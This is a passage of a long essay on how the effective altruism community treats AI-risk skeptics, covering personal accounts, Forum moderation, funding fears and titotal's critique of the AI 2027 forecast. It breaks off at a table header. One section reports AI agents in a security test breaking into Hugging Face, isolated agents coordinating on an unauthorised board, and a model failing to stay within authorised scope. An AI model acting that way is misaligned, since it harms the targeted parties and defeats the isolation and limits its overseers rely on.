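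MacAskill also thought the impression of unanimity was misleading. He wrote that core researchers were often much less certain than "the vibe" suggested, and that most researchers at the Global Priorities Institute in Oxford were pretty sceptical of existential risk from AI. A student in a local group might never meet these researchers.

Opinions can also converge without any pressure. An employee of 80,000 Hours, who put the risk this century at around 5%, described partly deferring to people who knew a great deal about AI and gave high estimates, but discounting their views somewhat because of worries about their social environment. That is a sensible way to treat expert opinion. But if many members do it, their estimates will cluster around those of a few people, and a skeptic will see a large majority that rests on only a few independent judgements.

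### A doubter among friends

In a 2022 account, Ada-Maaria Hyvärinen describes keeping her doubts about AI risk to herself, although nobody threatened her. She was a data scientist in Finland who organised events for the national effective altruism group in her free time. She had a master's degree in computer science and had worked on machine learning, but the AI she knew from work seemed neither powerful nor dangerous. She first heard about AI risk from two philosophy students in the group.

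She then spent several years avoiding the question. At first she said she was more worried about people misusing AI, for example in military drones. Later she said she didn't know enough because she hadn't finished Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, and then told herself she wasn't talented enough to work on the problem. When she turned to other existential risks, she noticed that she found them likely only in fields she knew nothing about. She wondered whether some biologists doubted the danger of engineered pandemics and kept quiet, just as she didn't really want to tell anyone that she didn't believe in AI risk.

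Eventually she read Bostrom's book and one by Stuart Russell and took a course on AI safety. She still had no settled opinion, and realised that she was afraid of concluding that AI risk didn't matter. In her account, the group kept welcoming her, her friends asked what she thought, and nobody punished her for doubting. She had barely met any AI safety professionals and didn't claim to know what they were like.

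Hyvärinen also wrote that in her early days in effective altruism, she had no idea how many leading figures took AI risk seriously. If she had known, she wrote, she might hastily have decided that the movement wasn't for her. People who make that decision at the start never become skeptics within the movement, and nobody will ask them about their experience.

### Barnett after Mechanize

Matthew Barnett complained of open hostility after he co-founded Mechanize, an AI startup. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, his page of short posts on the Forum, he wrote that a prominent member of the movement had called him a "sellout and traitor" on X simply for co-founding the company. He said that such reactions resembled a cult's behavior, and that he had seen much less of this in effective altruism ten years earlier. Commenters identified the critic as Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI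 development.

The insult was real and public, but Barnett's skepticism alone doesn't explain it. One defender pointed out that Barnett had publicly opposed slowing AI down long before he started the company. He was working at the time for Epoch, a research organisation that studies trends in AI and has received money from donors concerned about safety. Michael Dickens thought the accusation of treachery was about that money. In his view, donors had paid for research to help make AI safer, and Barnett was now allegedly using the results to speed AI up. Barnett denied this, saying that no charitable money had gone into the company and that it had no plans to make meaningful use of Epoch's data or tools.

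Readers also disagreed about Elmore's words. One thought she had said what many people were feeling. Another called her post unreasonable, judged her rather than Barnett for it, and was happy for him to keep calling himself an effective altruist. Several said she was on the fringe of the movement and didn't speak for it. One commenter found Barnett's defence unpersuasive but asked people not to vote his comment below zero, because it deserved a hearing.

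The person in Muehlhauser's thread who had felt little pressure held views very like Barnett's. If Barnett wrote that comment too, he was mostly ignored during years of dissent, then called a traitor when he founded a company. Even if he didn't, the timing of the attack suggests that members punish people more for working against the movement's aims than for doubting its arguments, as many groups do. A skeptic who only writes essays therefore has less to fear than one who wants to act on their conclusions.

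### Bouchard's estrangement

Yarrow Bouchard's main disagreement with the movement is about near-term AGI, so her account bears less directly on AI risk skepticism. In April 2025 she wrote in *Yarrow's Quick takes* that her heart was no longer in effective altruism. She said she still cared about effective charities and animals, but that the community where she had wanted to discuss them had only existed from about 2015 to 2017 or 2018.

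AGI was the first reason on her list. She said the subject had got completely out of hand and that 80,000 Hours and MacAskill had turned almost entirely to it. As a result, she said, she disagreed with most of what effective altruism was now about. Her other reasons included the influence of LessWrong's culture, sexual harassment, weak reactions to racism, and jargon. She had lost her community because its other members' interests had changed, not because anyone had thrown her out. That hurts, but it isn't retaliation. Jeroen Willems, who thought the shift towards AI was justified, told her that her voice was really important and that he hoped she would stay.

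By December 2025, after some of Bouchard's comments lost karma, the Forum's software had limited her to one comment a day until she earned 25 points on new ones. Her account was two and a half years old and had more than 1,000 karma. LessWrong's later rule change, which would exempt most established users from the escalating limits, evidently didn't help her on the Forum. She said the limits made her reluctant to criticise certain organisations and books, and were her main reason for thinking of giving up on the site.

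A user called Jason supported her, arguing that such limits discourage speech. He said the votes that restricted her were anonymous and came from a few people in one thread, possibly including people she was arguing with. None of the voters had to defend silencing her for days, or even notice that they were doing it. He thought that when an established user's score falls too low, a moderator should review the case before any limit applies.

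Thomas Kwa had looked through the comments and mostly disagreed with her complaint. He thought people had often downvoted them because they found the reasoning bad, and he advised her to be friendlier and give more context. Asked what he meant by context, he said it helps if readers don't see you as a member of "the outgroup", the people a community considers opponents. He said he was describing this effect, not defending it, and conceded that a person can be correct and still lose points, especially with the least thoughtful quarter of voters.

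In January 2026 the moderators limited Bouchard to two comments a week, with no end date. Toby Tremlett later explained that this was because of how she disagreed with people, not because she disagreed. He mentioned snarky comments, overly literal readings of other users, and the quantity of her writing, which he recalled once made up almost a fifth of the words on the Forum in a week. She replied that she had asked for examples and received none, and that the moderators tolerated worse behaviour towards her. One user who disagreed with her about AI thought the restriction unjustified and said that the people she argued with had sometimes behaved worse. Another user, who said that long and detailed disputes put them off commenting at all, thanked the moderators.

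Bouchard lost standing on the Forum, but it is hard to say how much of this was due to her opinions. People who defend an unpopular view get into more arguments than others, so they write more, repeat themselves more, and have more chances to be curt. A moderator can judge each comment fairly and still restrict dissenters more often than other people.

### Twenty-two interviews

Most of these accounts come from people who chose to complain in public. Lukas Trötzmüller instead sought out skeptics for *Why EAs are skeptical about AI Safety* (2022), interviewing 22 members of effective altruism he found through a Reddit forum, a Facebook group and two Slack channels for local groups. His invitation asked for people who believed AI safety gets too much attention and is overblown.

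He used two screening questions to select interviewees. They had to say either that general AI could not plausibly lead to human extinction, leaving aside cases where bad actors use it as a tool, or that AI safety is overrated as a cause within effective altruism. Some of them may have thought extinction quite possible and objected only to how much attention it gets, which wouldn't make them AI risk skeptics in the sense used here.

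Trötzmüller believed in a substantial risk from AI this century, and the interviews didn't meaningfully change his mind. He wanted to understand the skeptics and help others explain AI safety better, and he raised counterarguments only to clarify what people meant. Many objections were technical. One translator had heard for decades that machines were about to take over translation, and still had to correct their mistakes. Others thought computers would run into limits on power and chip manufacturing, or that a single AI system couldn't defeat millions of cooperating people. Interviewees also complained about status, echo chambers and the movement's reliance on a few thinkers.

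Those last complaints are about how members form their beliefs, not about being punished. But Trötzmüller didn't ask whether anyone had lost friends or work, or was afraid to speak, so his interviewees' silence on the subject proves very little.

His sample also leaves out many of the people with most to lose. About 65% of the interviewees spent five hours a week or less on effective altruism, including work in any career they had chosen for its impact, and only 15% spent more than 20. Someone who has a job elsewhere and gives the movement a few hours a week can call AI safety overblown without risking their income. A skeptic at an organisation that depends on the movement's donors would have had more reason to ignore the invitation, and people who had already left in frustration were unlikely to see it.

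The interviews do show that ordinary local groups included skeptics, and that it wasn't hard to find 22 who would talk to a stranger. They had also given the subject some thought, since 90% had spent at least ten hours on AI safety and 45% used AI or machine learning in their jobs. Trötzmüller thought some of their arguments were quite well reasoned. He believed that other arguments had convincing answers the interviewees had never come across. That suggests the skeptics weren't hearing from people who might have answered them, though not necessarily because of hostility.

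### The paper that cost its authors friends

The best-known account of personal loss comes from Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, a researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. They published a paper on existential risk research at the end of 2021, and Cremer's Forum post, *Democratising Risk* (2021), described how people had reacted to the drafts.

They criticized the methods of the whole field, not the claim that AI is dangerous. They argued that its most influential approach, which they called techno-utopian, looks like neutral analysis of risk but assumes one particular vision of a good future. They also objected that writers in the field too readily assume that nobody can stop a technology. One commenter noted that the paper treats preventing the development of AGI as a real option, which is close to the opposite of what most AI risk skeptics want. The case is therefore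 evidence about how the movement treats critics of its leading thinkers, and only indirectly about how it treats skeptics.

Cremer and Kemp published version 28 of their paper. About 20 or more people had reviewed it, and the pair had chosen around half of them because they expected them to disagree. Cremer said that she and Kemp lost "sleep, time, friends, collaborators, and mentors". The quarrels were over whether to publish at all, whether funders would turn against the pair and their institutions, and whether the authors they criticised would be upset. Some reviewers accused them of lacking rigour and of having bad intentions. Cremer also said that many members of the community had behaved just as one would hope, judging the arguments on their merits and improving them.

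She also complained about the burden of proof. She wrote that reviewers heavily contested the case for democracy despite reams of evidence for it, while the field had adopted differential technological development (speeding up protective technologies and slowing down dangerous ones) with almost no peer-reviewed research behind it. She said the best predictor of how badly a reviewer reacted was how strongly they identified with effective altruism. This is an impression rather than a measurement, since there were about 20 reviewers and the authors had picked them partly for their likely opposition. Reviewers close to the movement may also have reacted worse because they knew more of the possible replies to the paper.

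The fear about money came from certain reviewers, often senior scholars, who told Cremer and Kemp privately that criticising central figures could make it impossible to get grants from sources such as Open Philanthropy. According to Cremer, some of these reviewers tried to prevent publication, largely because they were afraid of offending funders. She and Kemp admitted that they didn't know whether these concerns were warranted. Her post doesn't mention any threat from a funder or any lost grant.

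Funders replied in the comments. MacAskill said it pained him to hear what had happened, and invited people to email him if they wanted money for in-depth criticism of effective altruism or of longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. Another grantmaker promised that such criticism wouldn't count as "a black mark" in his funding decisions. A commenter from Open Philanthropy was glad the paper had come out, and said that whoever had warned the authors about angry funders hadn't spoken for that organisation. The head of EA Funds, which runs several of the movement's smaller grant programmes, said it was interested in paying for critiques of popular ideas.

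These promises are some evidence, because the people who made them controlled money and could be held to their word, though they came too late to save the friendships. They don't show what the same people would have done in private, and a funder who wanted to punish a critic would be unlikely to announce it.

Others in the thread thought the paper deserved much of its reception. The most detailed critic said that it tried to do too much and asserted points it should have argued for. This critic found it egregious that the paper questioned why steering technologies at different speeds should be more feasible than banning some outright, but didn't present the standard answers. The critic also asked what "tried to prevent" publication meant in practice, and whether the threat to funding was "real or imagined". A defender replied that the paper was meant only to show how moral values shape the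 techno-utopian approach's conclusions, not to refute the approach.

Bad arguments are a reason to send a draft back, and they could explain why reviewers were harsh, but they wouldn't explain why some tried to stop publication on the grounds that funders might be offended. The critic also wrote that funders have a responsibility to limit the reach of wrong arguments that would do harm if people believed them, which was unlikely to reassure anyone worried about money. Another commenter called the strong form of this view seriously problematic, and said that if it were common in the movement, that would be a reason to believe Cremer and Kemp.

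Cremer's relationship with the movement didn't recover. In her essay *How effective altruists ignored risk* (2023), she described disagreeing with the movement's core assumptions as "rather exhausting". She published it after the collapse of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been one of the movement's largest donors. In a later Forum comment, posting as CarlaZoeC, she said she still didn't spend time there and asked anyone who wanted a response to message her privately.

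### Fear without retaliation

Cremer and Kemp lost friendships and collaborations, even if no funder ever intended to harm them. Scholars who feared that funders might react badly to Cremer and Kemp's paper pressured them, and that pressure contributed to the losses. This could have happened without the funders doing anything or knowing about the paper.

Such a belief is hard to dislodge. Suppose a researcher lives on a grant of $80,000 a year and thinks there is a 5% chance that a critical post will cost her the renewal. Publishing has an expected cost of $4,000, she wouldn't be paid for the post, and most of the benefits would go to other people, so she stays quiet. The true chance may have been zero, and the funder may have enjoyed the post, but she never finds out because she didn't publish. Her colleagues, who are making the same calculation, don't find out either, though seeing her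 grant renewed would have reassured them.

Those who do speak up can't easily correct others' overestimates of the danger, because they are often the people with the least at stake. When a critic with a university salary comes to no harm, a researcher who depends on a single funder learns little about what would happen to her. Well-meant warnings make the overestimates worse. A senior scholar who tells a younger one to be careful may only want to protect her, but the younger scholar will then overestimate the danger on an expert's authority, and may pass the warning on.

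There is good evidence that the fear exists. Many members privately thanked Cremer and Kemp for standing "in the firing line", and some said they agreed with the paper but asked not to be linked to it. A year later, RobertM (2023), who disapproved of such caution, reported the same thing in *Speak the truth, even if your voice trembles*. He wrote that since moving to Berkeley to work on LessWrong, he kept hearing that people were reluctant to voice criticism, and it surprised him every time. Most of them were afraid of annoying an important funder, either by criticising ideas the funder supported or by raising concerns about the funder's honesty.

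RobertM didn't blame anyone for having or discussing these fears, but thought it harmful to act on them. He laid out the possible outcomes according to whether a person publishes a criticism, whether it is accurate and whether the funder then pays for their work. He argued that withholding an accurate criticism does harm even when publishing it might cost a grant. This is persuasive as a claim about the community, which needs to know when its funders are wrong, but less helpful to the researcher with the $80,000 grant, who alone risks her income for a benefit everyone shares. His post appeared two months after FTX collapsed, when criticism of funders was widely discussed, and the fears he described were about criticism in general. Neither he nor Cremer reported how many of these worried people doubted AI risk.

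In January 2023 a group of pseudonymous critics argued that effective altruism discourages deep criticism of itself. One researcher disagreed and asked which major critiques, apart from Cremer and Kemp's, had appeared under pseudonyms or brought serious personal consequences for their authors. He thought the movement was unusually open to criticism, and gave his own critique of GiveWell as an example. The group answered that he was well known, worked at a central organisation and mostly shared its outlook, so readers would take his criticism better. They also said there were few examples of suppressed work because people who are afraid don't publish.

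That last reply is true, but it would also be true if the problem were imaginary. If silence counts as evidence of fear, a lack of complaints can never be evidence that people aren't afraid. The private messages to Cremer and the conversations RobertM describes are better evidence, because in them people said they were holding back and gave a reason.

Pseudonyms are similarly ambiguous. Cremer and Kemp considered publishing anonymously and decided against it, so for them a pseudonym would have been protection. Other people use one because they always do online, or because they don't want an employer outside the movement to find their posts. Not every skeptic with an invented username is hiding, and Grilo, Barnett and Bouchard post their skepticism under their own names. By early 2023, the Forum had enough throwaway accounts that users argued about whether there were too many and why critics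 felt they needed them.

A pseudonym also stops protecting a critic once someone correctly guesses who they are. In one argument on the Forum, a commenter had to deny being Cremer and said it was odd to assume that only one person could disagree.

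## The case that skeptics are welcomed and that hard replies are earned

Many members of effective altruism say these accounts don't match their experience. They say that members like criticism and seek it out, that people with very high estimates of AI risk also feel pressure to tone them down, and that skeptics who get harsh replies have usually argued badly.

### A taste for criticism

Scott Alexander's 2022 essay *Criticism of Criticism of Criticism*, which ClaireZabel (2022) excerpted on the Forum, compares two kinds of criticism. Specific criticism examines one decision, as a critique of Open Philanthropy's criminal justice programme did. What Alexander called paradigmatic criticism attacks a whole way of thinking, for example by saying that the movement cares too much about individuals and too little about social structures. He could predict the conclusion of the paradigmatic critique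 pretty well, but before reading the specific one he couldn't have guessed whether it would find the programme better or worse than others.

ClaireZabel, who posted the essay in a personal capacity, worked at Open Philanthropy, the movement's largest funder, though not on that programme. The essay treated a critique of her employer as more informative than vaguer attacks, and her sharing it is a good sign for people who criticise grants.

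Alexander was less flattering about the movement's love of criticism in general. He thought organisations might accept sweeping criticism to fend off specific criticism, which can force somebody to change something. In a follow-up on the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2022), he said he had expected someone to argue the opposite, that organisations accept specific criticism to fend off sweeping attacks, and that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz had since written something of the sort. Because the two theories together can explain away any welcome a critic receives, it is more useful to ask whether the criticism changed anything.

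Some skeptics have received warm praise. A Forum user called JWS (2023) gave out end-of-year joke awards, partly because many people found the criticism on the site stressful. JWS sometimes disagreed with titotal but always learned a lot from working out where and why, and hoped titotal would stick around. The awards also included praise for the blog of David Thorstad, a philosopher who disputes common claims about existential risk. In 2024 JWS honoured Vasco Grilo and Matthew Barnett. JWS had often thought Barnett's posts couldn't be right, but credited them with a major change in JWS's view of how to make AI safe.

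JWS may not be typical, though. After a 2024 conference in London, JWS wrote that the movement's AI safety wing around San Francisco had lost its claim to lead but still controlled much of the community's money and power. JWS had asked people there how members could push back, and got no clear answer. Someone with those views has more reason than most to welcome a good skeptic. And titotal's 2024 award was for checking cost-effectiveness estimates in a debate about global health and animal welfare, not AI.

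Titotal, who complained in the Muehlhauser thread of massive social pressure, has also called the community generally lovely and reported plenty of praise and encouragement. Those remarks appeared in a Forum post about why so much criticism of effective altruism is hostile or lazy, and so has little chance of persuading a believer. Titotal said that writing skeptical posts had at times been unpleasant and bad for their mental health, but mostly blamed the poor criticism on what they called motivation gaps.

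Someone who thinks AI may kill everyone has a strong reason to spend a career saying so, while someone who thinks it won't has a strong reason to work on something else. Similarly, Christians knock on doors because they think souls are at stake, but an atheist who thinks nothing is at stake stays at home. The few people who do write against AI risk are often angry, politically motivated or looking for a laugh. Titotal imagined a school leaver called Emily who hears the case for AI risk from friendly professionals, looks for the other side and finds mostly insults. She concludes that the risk is high, but the imbalance shouldn't have persuaded her, because she would have found it even if the risk were tiny.

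One reader doubted that pay would turn people who write hit pieces into careful critics. This reader thought that good work on both sides comes from people who love inquiry, and that people lost money and standing by doing much of the early writing on AI risk. Another reader answered that motivation could be necessary for good criticism but not sufficient. Either way, titotal's argument gives members a reason to forgive some rudeness in skeptics. titotal also openly asked for favouritism, wanting readers to promote a skeptical article over an equally good one that warns of AI risk, because the skeptical one is rarer.

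The best reply to all this praise is that members could sincerely welcome criticism that doesn't threaten the movement's main cause and still resist criticism that does. If a critique of the criminal justice grants persuaded everybody, the funder would lose one programme, whereas an equally persuasive critique of AI risk would make about a third of the funder's 2025 giving look misplaced and hundreds of people would have to reconsider their careers.

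Titotal also noticed that careful critics were easy to ignore. A hostile magazine article by the philosopher Leif Wenar drew a lot of discussion, several follow-up posts and a reply from Alexander. At around the same time, Thorstad published a peer-reviewed paper arguing against the idea that AI will rapidly improve itself to superintelligence, which got modest upvotes and a few comments. Nobody was unkind to him, but a skeptic deciding how to write would learn from this that hostile criticism gets more attention than careful argument.

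### People with high estimates hold back too

Soares (2025), in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, gives examples of believers softening their views outside the movement, as a commenter in Muehlhauser's thread had suggested they do. At a dinner with an elected official, he urged the other guests to say what they really thought about AI. The boldest remark was that future systems might help Iran work out how to build nuclear material. The official replied that they were worried about much bigger dangers, and that superintelligence could start wiping out humanity in as little as three years.

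Soares thinks many people who understand the danger are too cowardly when they talk about it, especially in Washington. He also criticised friends who had helped draft SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed. He had advised them to be much more explicit about extinction, and thought politicians saw the milder bill as an ordinary attempt to regulate a new industry.

Some readers thought he had misread people's motives. One, who put the risk at roughly 25%, said they couldn't honestly just tell politicians that AI development should stop, because a badly planned stop could make many possible futures much worse. Another thought people muffled their message more because they worked at AI companies than because they were timid about their estimates. Outsiders can easily mistake real uncertainty for fear, and titotal may have made this mistake in forming the impression that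 some moderates secretly think AI risk is nonsense.

Soares's account makes it less likely that social pressure pushes people only towards alarm. But the people he describes were mostly worried about how politicians would react. Their colleagues shared their fears, and an employer in AI safety would be unlikely to sack someone for thinking the danger too great. A skeptic in the movement is more likely to be hiding their opinion from those colleagues, so the two may face different risks even if they feel equally awkward about speaking up.

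Even the size of the distortion depends on how one measures it. Suppose one member privately puts the risk at 90% but says 50% in public, while another believes 0.1% and says 5%. The alarmed member has shifted their estimate by 40 percentage points and the skeptic by about 5. But the alarmed member has divided their odds by 9, while the skeptic has multiplied theirs by more than 50. To find out which kind of shift is more common, someone would have to compare anonymous and signed estimates from both alarmed and skeptical members.

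Relieving the pressure on people who worry about AI can also add to the pressure on skeptics. Soares suggested asking dismissive people what they know that Nobel laureates, heads of AI companies and the most cited researchers don't. He added in the comments that hardly anyone who has studied the subject thinks the danger is really small. Readers quickly gave counterexamples, including Quintin Pope, a critic of doom arguments. One reader remembered Pope's estimate as about 1%. A newcomer with doubts who hears a leading figure talk this way might well decide to keep quiet.

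Another reader warned that when a speaker treats a disputed belief as obvious, listeners wonder whether the speaker thinks they are idiots and find it harder to ask for reasons. Soares agreed that it helps to consider what listeners already believe, and said he didn't want anyone to be condescending.

### Skeptical claims that have aged badly

Some hard replies are just corrections. Skeptics have often based their arguments on things AI systems couldn't do, and several of those things are now possible. Most of these arguments are about near-term AGI, but people also use them to claim that the risk is small.

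Skeptics often say that language models repeat patterns from their training data and fail at anything new. The ARC-AGI tests, which contain unfamiliar puzzles that people can solve without special knowledge, used to support this claim. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* reported that when the third version came out in March 2026, people could solve all of its environments, while the best AI system scored about 0.5%. In September, the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported a score of 62.7% under standard conditions and 99.9% with memory features designed by OpenAI. It was fair to correct anyone who was still quoting the March score in September.

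It was also once reasonable to say that AI could manage short programming jobs but not long ones. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures this with a "time horizon". A model with a one-hour time horizon completes about half of the tasks that would take a skilled person an hour. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the figure at 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025, though a later correction lowered recent figures by up to a fifth. By May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, about the limit of what METR's tasks can reliably measure.

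The Mechanize founders argued that language models had become easier to control, which is a claim about risk itself. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a security test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR investigated the following month and found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. In September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved a newer model that, in internal tests, didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope.

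These events count against the expectation that control would improve steadily, but they don't refute the founders' broader claim that companies can fix problems as they appear. OpenAI's tests caught the newer model's behaviour before the public release, and none of these failures came close to killing everyone. Believers could reply that companies can't fix a problem afterwards if the system is powerful enough to stop them. Both sides should reconsider the details of their arguments, but the new evidence doesn't settle this disagreement.

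Forecasts of when AGI will arrive also remain far apart. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the median expert expected AGI in 2050 and the median superforecaster, someone with an excellent forecasting record, in 2047. Those dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, and the definition requires it to outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. In July 2026, the forecast on the public forecasting site Metaculus, which uses a different definition, was that the first general AI system would arrive in October 2032. The institute has warned that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

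Even very fast AI progress wouldn't settle how likely extinction is. Two skeptics could both put the chance at 1% for different reasons. One thinks there is only a 2% chance that AI will become powerful enough to threaten humanity this century, but a 50% chance that it would then kill everyone. The other is certain that such AI is coming and sees a 1% chance that it would kill everyone. If new results convince both that powerful AI is on its way, the first skeptic should move to 50%, but the second has no reason to move. Members who answer the second skeptic with a list of records AI has broken have missed the argument, and a brusque tone would then be hard to excuse.

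### A skeptic takes on AI 2027

titotal's critique of *AI 2027* is perhaps the best test of how the movement responds to high-quality skepticism. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by a small group called the AI Futures Project, tells a month-by-month story in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027 and then either kills everyone or doesn't, depending on government policy. Nearly a million people visited its website within weeks. None of its authors had 2027 as their median forecast, the date by which they thought superintelligence was as likely as not to arrive, but they considered 2027 plausible and published research and computer models to support it.

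At first titotal, a physicist who works with computer models, planned to ignore the AI 2027 story and wait for its predictions to fail. But the story kept spreading, and in June 2025 titotal published *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. It examined the forecast of when companies would have a "superhuman coder", an AI system that can do the work of their best programmers far faster and more cheaply. The critique dealt with dates, not whether such a system would be dangerous. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the forecast, checked a draft for factual errors, and titotal said the team had been open to criticism and generally kind.

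The simpler of the team's two models starts with a time horizon of 15 minutes, based on tasks that AI completes 80% of the time instead of half the time. The horizon first doubles in 4.5 months. In one version, which the forecasters weighted at 40 to 45%, each doubling then takes 10% less time than the one before, so the second takes about 4.1 months and the third about 3.6. The horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, because infinitely many doublings take a total of 4.5 divided by 0.1 months.

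Titotal pointed out that the starting point makes no difference to that date. An AI system that could only do tasks lasting a nanosecond would also reach an infinite horizon in 45 months. Titotal argued that a curve this strange needs strong evidence, and that 11 data points weren't enough. To show this, titotal fitted two curves to the same past results, each with three adjustable numbers. They matched the data almost equally well, but by 2030 one reached an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. Titotal also drew six possible futures, in which superhuman coders arrived at different times from 2026 onward or not at all, and endorsed none of them.

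Lifland replied on the Forum less than five hours after the critique appeared. He thanked titotal, listed some mistakes the team would correct, and promised $500 from a bounty for useful criticism that the team had already advertised. A full answer, *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, followed in December, with an apology for the delay. The main points came out like this:

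| Titotal's objection | The team's answer |
|---|---|
| Run backwards, the model gives implausible figures for how much AI had already sped up research | Conceded: the code had a bug |
| A graph that the team shared widely didn't come from the model | Conceded, with an apology |
| One argument for faster growth, based on shorter delays before release, really points to slower growth | Conceded: the team agreed to remove it |
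| A curve fitted to test scores never fed into the simulation | Partly conceded: the write-up should have said that forecasters adjusted the dates by judgement |
| Ever-faster doubling gets too much weight | Disputed: it should have had more, though the original reasoning was underdeveloped |
| The date of an infinite horizon doesn't depend on the starting point | Disputed: anyone who lowers the starting point should also lengthen the first doubling |
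| Nobody should base life decisions on such a weak model | Disputed: judgement plus a flawed model is better than judgement alone |

The bug was in how the model calculated AI's effect on the speed of research. In the model, AI multiplied that speed by 1.1 at the start and by 8.5 by the time of a superhuman coder. For the halfway point, the code used the geometric mean of those two numbers, 3.06. According to the team's *Response*, Lifland had meant to take the geometric mean of only the gains over normal speed, 0.1 and 7.5, which gives a multiplier of 1.87. The model therefore made research accelerate too early. Titotal hadn't found the faulty line but had noticed a symptom. The model implied that progress in 2025 was 66% faster than in 2022, while one of its own forecasters put the boost from AI tools at 3 to 30%.

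Fixing that bug moved the median date for a superhuman coder by nine months. The team also dealt with other problems raised by titotal and a second critic, Peter Johnson, and added a few improvements of its own. All these changes moved Lifland's median in the simpler model from August 2027 to November 2029 and lowered the probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%. In June, Lifland had written that the critique wouldn't significantly move the team's overall median, but he later edited his comment to say that it plausibly would.

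Johnson got $500 too. In the earlier post about motivation gaps, Titotal had complained of never having earned a cent from skeptical articles, so the bounty was a real change. But it was small for a critique almost as long as the document it criticised, and would come to $10 an hour if the work took 50 hours.

The team gave two arguments for its ever-faster doubling. First, an AI system that beats people at tasks of every length has, by the team's definition, an infinite time horizon, and steady exponential growth would never reach one. Second, planning and correcting mistakes matter more as tasks get longer, and these skills carry over between long tasks, so going from 1,000-year tasks to 2,000-year tasks should be easier than going from one minute to two. Both arguments make some eventual acceleration plausible, but they provide much less evidence about whether it starts at 15 minutes.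 Lifland himself thought that substantial acceleration would begin once AI could do tasks that take somewhere between weeks and months.

Other readers argued about whether a critic should offer a better model. Ben West asked which less shoddy model he should base his decisions on, since titotal hadn't offered one. Gregory Lewis replied that titotal had given an alternative, which was to choose plans that would still work if AI developed in very different ways. JWS added that a bad model can be worse than none, citing an economics paper that politicians had used to justify austerity before other researchers found a spreadsheet error in it. Lifland basically agreed with titotal's advice about plans, but thought it was hard to follow without at least a rough idea of how likely different futures are.

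Lewis and JWS were right that a critic can show a calculation is wrong without doing a better one. Requiring skeptics to produce their own forecast first would be unfair, especially when their point is that nobody can forecast this well. But West's question was also fair, because someone choosing a degree has to guess when AI will transform the job market, and refusing to write the guess down doesn't improve it.

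Even people who admired the critique disliked parts of it. *The practical value of flawed models*, a LessWrong reply, called it phenomenal but described titotal as far too confident about its philosophical conclusions. In *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts* (2025), Zvi Mowshowitz thanked titotal, called the substance excellent, and noted that the critique had earned more karma on each of the two forums than any of his own posts. But he objected to the word "bad" in its title, and to judging a forecast by the standards of physics when most claims about AI's future would fail those standards much faster.

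Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, defended the title of titotal's critique. He said titotal had already discussed the errors with the authors in private and was now telling everyone else that the model didn't deserve its prestige. In the LessWrong discussion of Mowshowitz's post, someone who had helped with *AI 2027* replied that *AI 2027* hadn't done anything as crude as calling its opponents' work bad in a title. These complaints are about manners, and titotal could have made every point under a politer title.

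Mowshowitz went further when he listed the headlines of titotal's recent blog posts, most of them skeptical about AI or critical of the movement. He said he wasn't accusing titotal of having an axe to grind, "but it is what it is". Readers didn't need to know titotal's opinions to judge the curves, because titotal had published the code. Still, the list took up a few lines of a very long reply that mostly dealt with the arguments. Mowshowitz sided with titotal against the team on one of those arguments, about release delays.

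Later results have been closer to the team's starting assumptions than to the more cautious alternatives. Titotal had warned that the recent speed-up in time horizons might be a blip, and that they would then return to doubling every seven months. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), the UK AI Security Institute found that METR's 80% horizon was doubling every 4.2 months, close to the team's 4.5. That makes a blip less likely, but it doesn't show that each doubling is faster than the last.

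Titotal received quick thanks, a detailed answer, corrections and some money, which is better treatment than most critics get anywhere. But the critique was exceptional work, aimed at a team that had offered to pay for criticism. It also did not challenge the movement's main cause, since a reader could accept every objection and still think that AI is the greatest danger facing humanity.

The episode also somewhat supports the complaint that members don't check alarming claims carefully enough. The team said that hundreds of people had reviewed the text of *AI 2027* before publication, although some saw only parts of it. The research was still published with a bug that shifted its dates by nine months and a graph that didn't come from the model. A skeptic working in their spare time exposed both problems.

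## What votes on the Effective Altruism Forum show

On 13 September 2026, titotal's critique of *AI 2027* had 286 points, the fourth-highest score of any post that Forum users had tagged as AI risk skepticism. One high score is weak evidence of how readers treat skeptics in general, and nobody seems to have published a study comparing votes on skeptical posts with votes on posts that express alarm.

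The closest evidence is *Getting a feel for changes of karma and controversy*, though it doesn't look at AI skepticism separately. It uses data on about 5,000 posts, roughly everything on the Forum at the time, and finds that average karma per post rose steadily before levelling off a bit. Old posts with low scores may have disappointed their readers or simply had fewer of them, so it also ranks posts relative to how active the Forum was when they appeared. It measures controversy by how many votes a post got and how its downvotes compared with its upvotes.

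The rise in average karma can make comparisons of skeptics' scores across years misleading. James Fodor posted a five-part critique of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in December 2018, and in September 2026 its parts had between 3 and 22 points each. His 2025 post on why he still doubted AGI by 2030 had 134. Forum users may have become more receptive to skeptics in between, but posts of every kind tended to score lower in the early years.

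### Twenty tagged posts and sixty-one others

Comparing posts from the same months is fairer. On 13 September 2026, the EA Forum listed about 180 posts under the tag "AI risk skepticism". The table below includes all of those from April and May 2023, May 2024, and November and December 2024, regardless of karma. Those months also have plenty of AI safety posts for comparison.

"Risk" marks posts arguing that the danger is small, or smaller than people think. "Argument" marks posts that criticize a common argument or policy. "AGI" marks doubts about how soon AGI will arrive, how fast AI will improve or how capable it will become. "Other" covers questions, unclear positions and posts by people who clearly want more done about AI safety. The labels are rough because they are based mostly on the posts' titles.

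| Date | Post | Author | Position | Karma | Comments |
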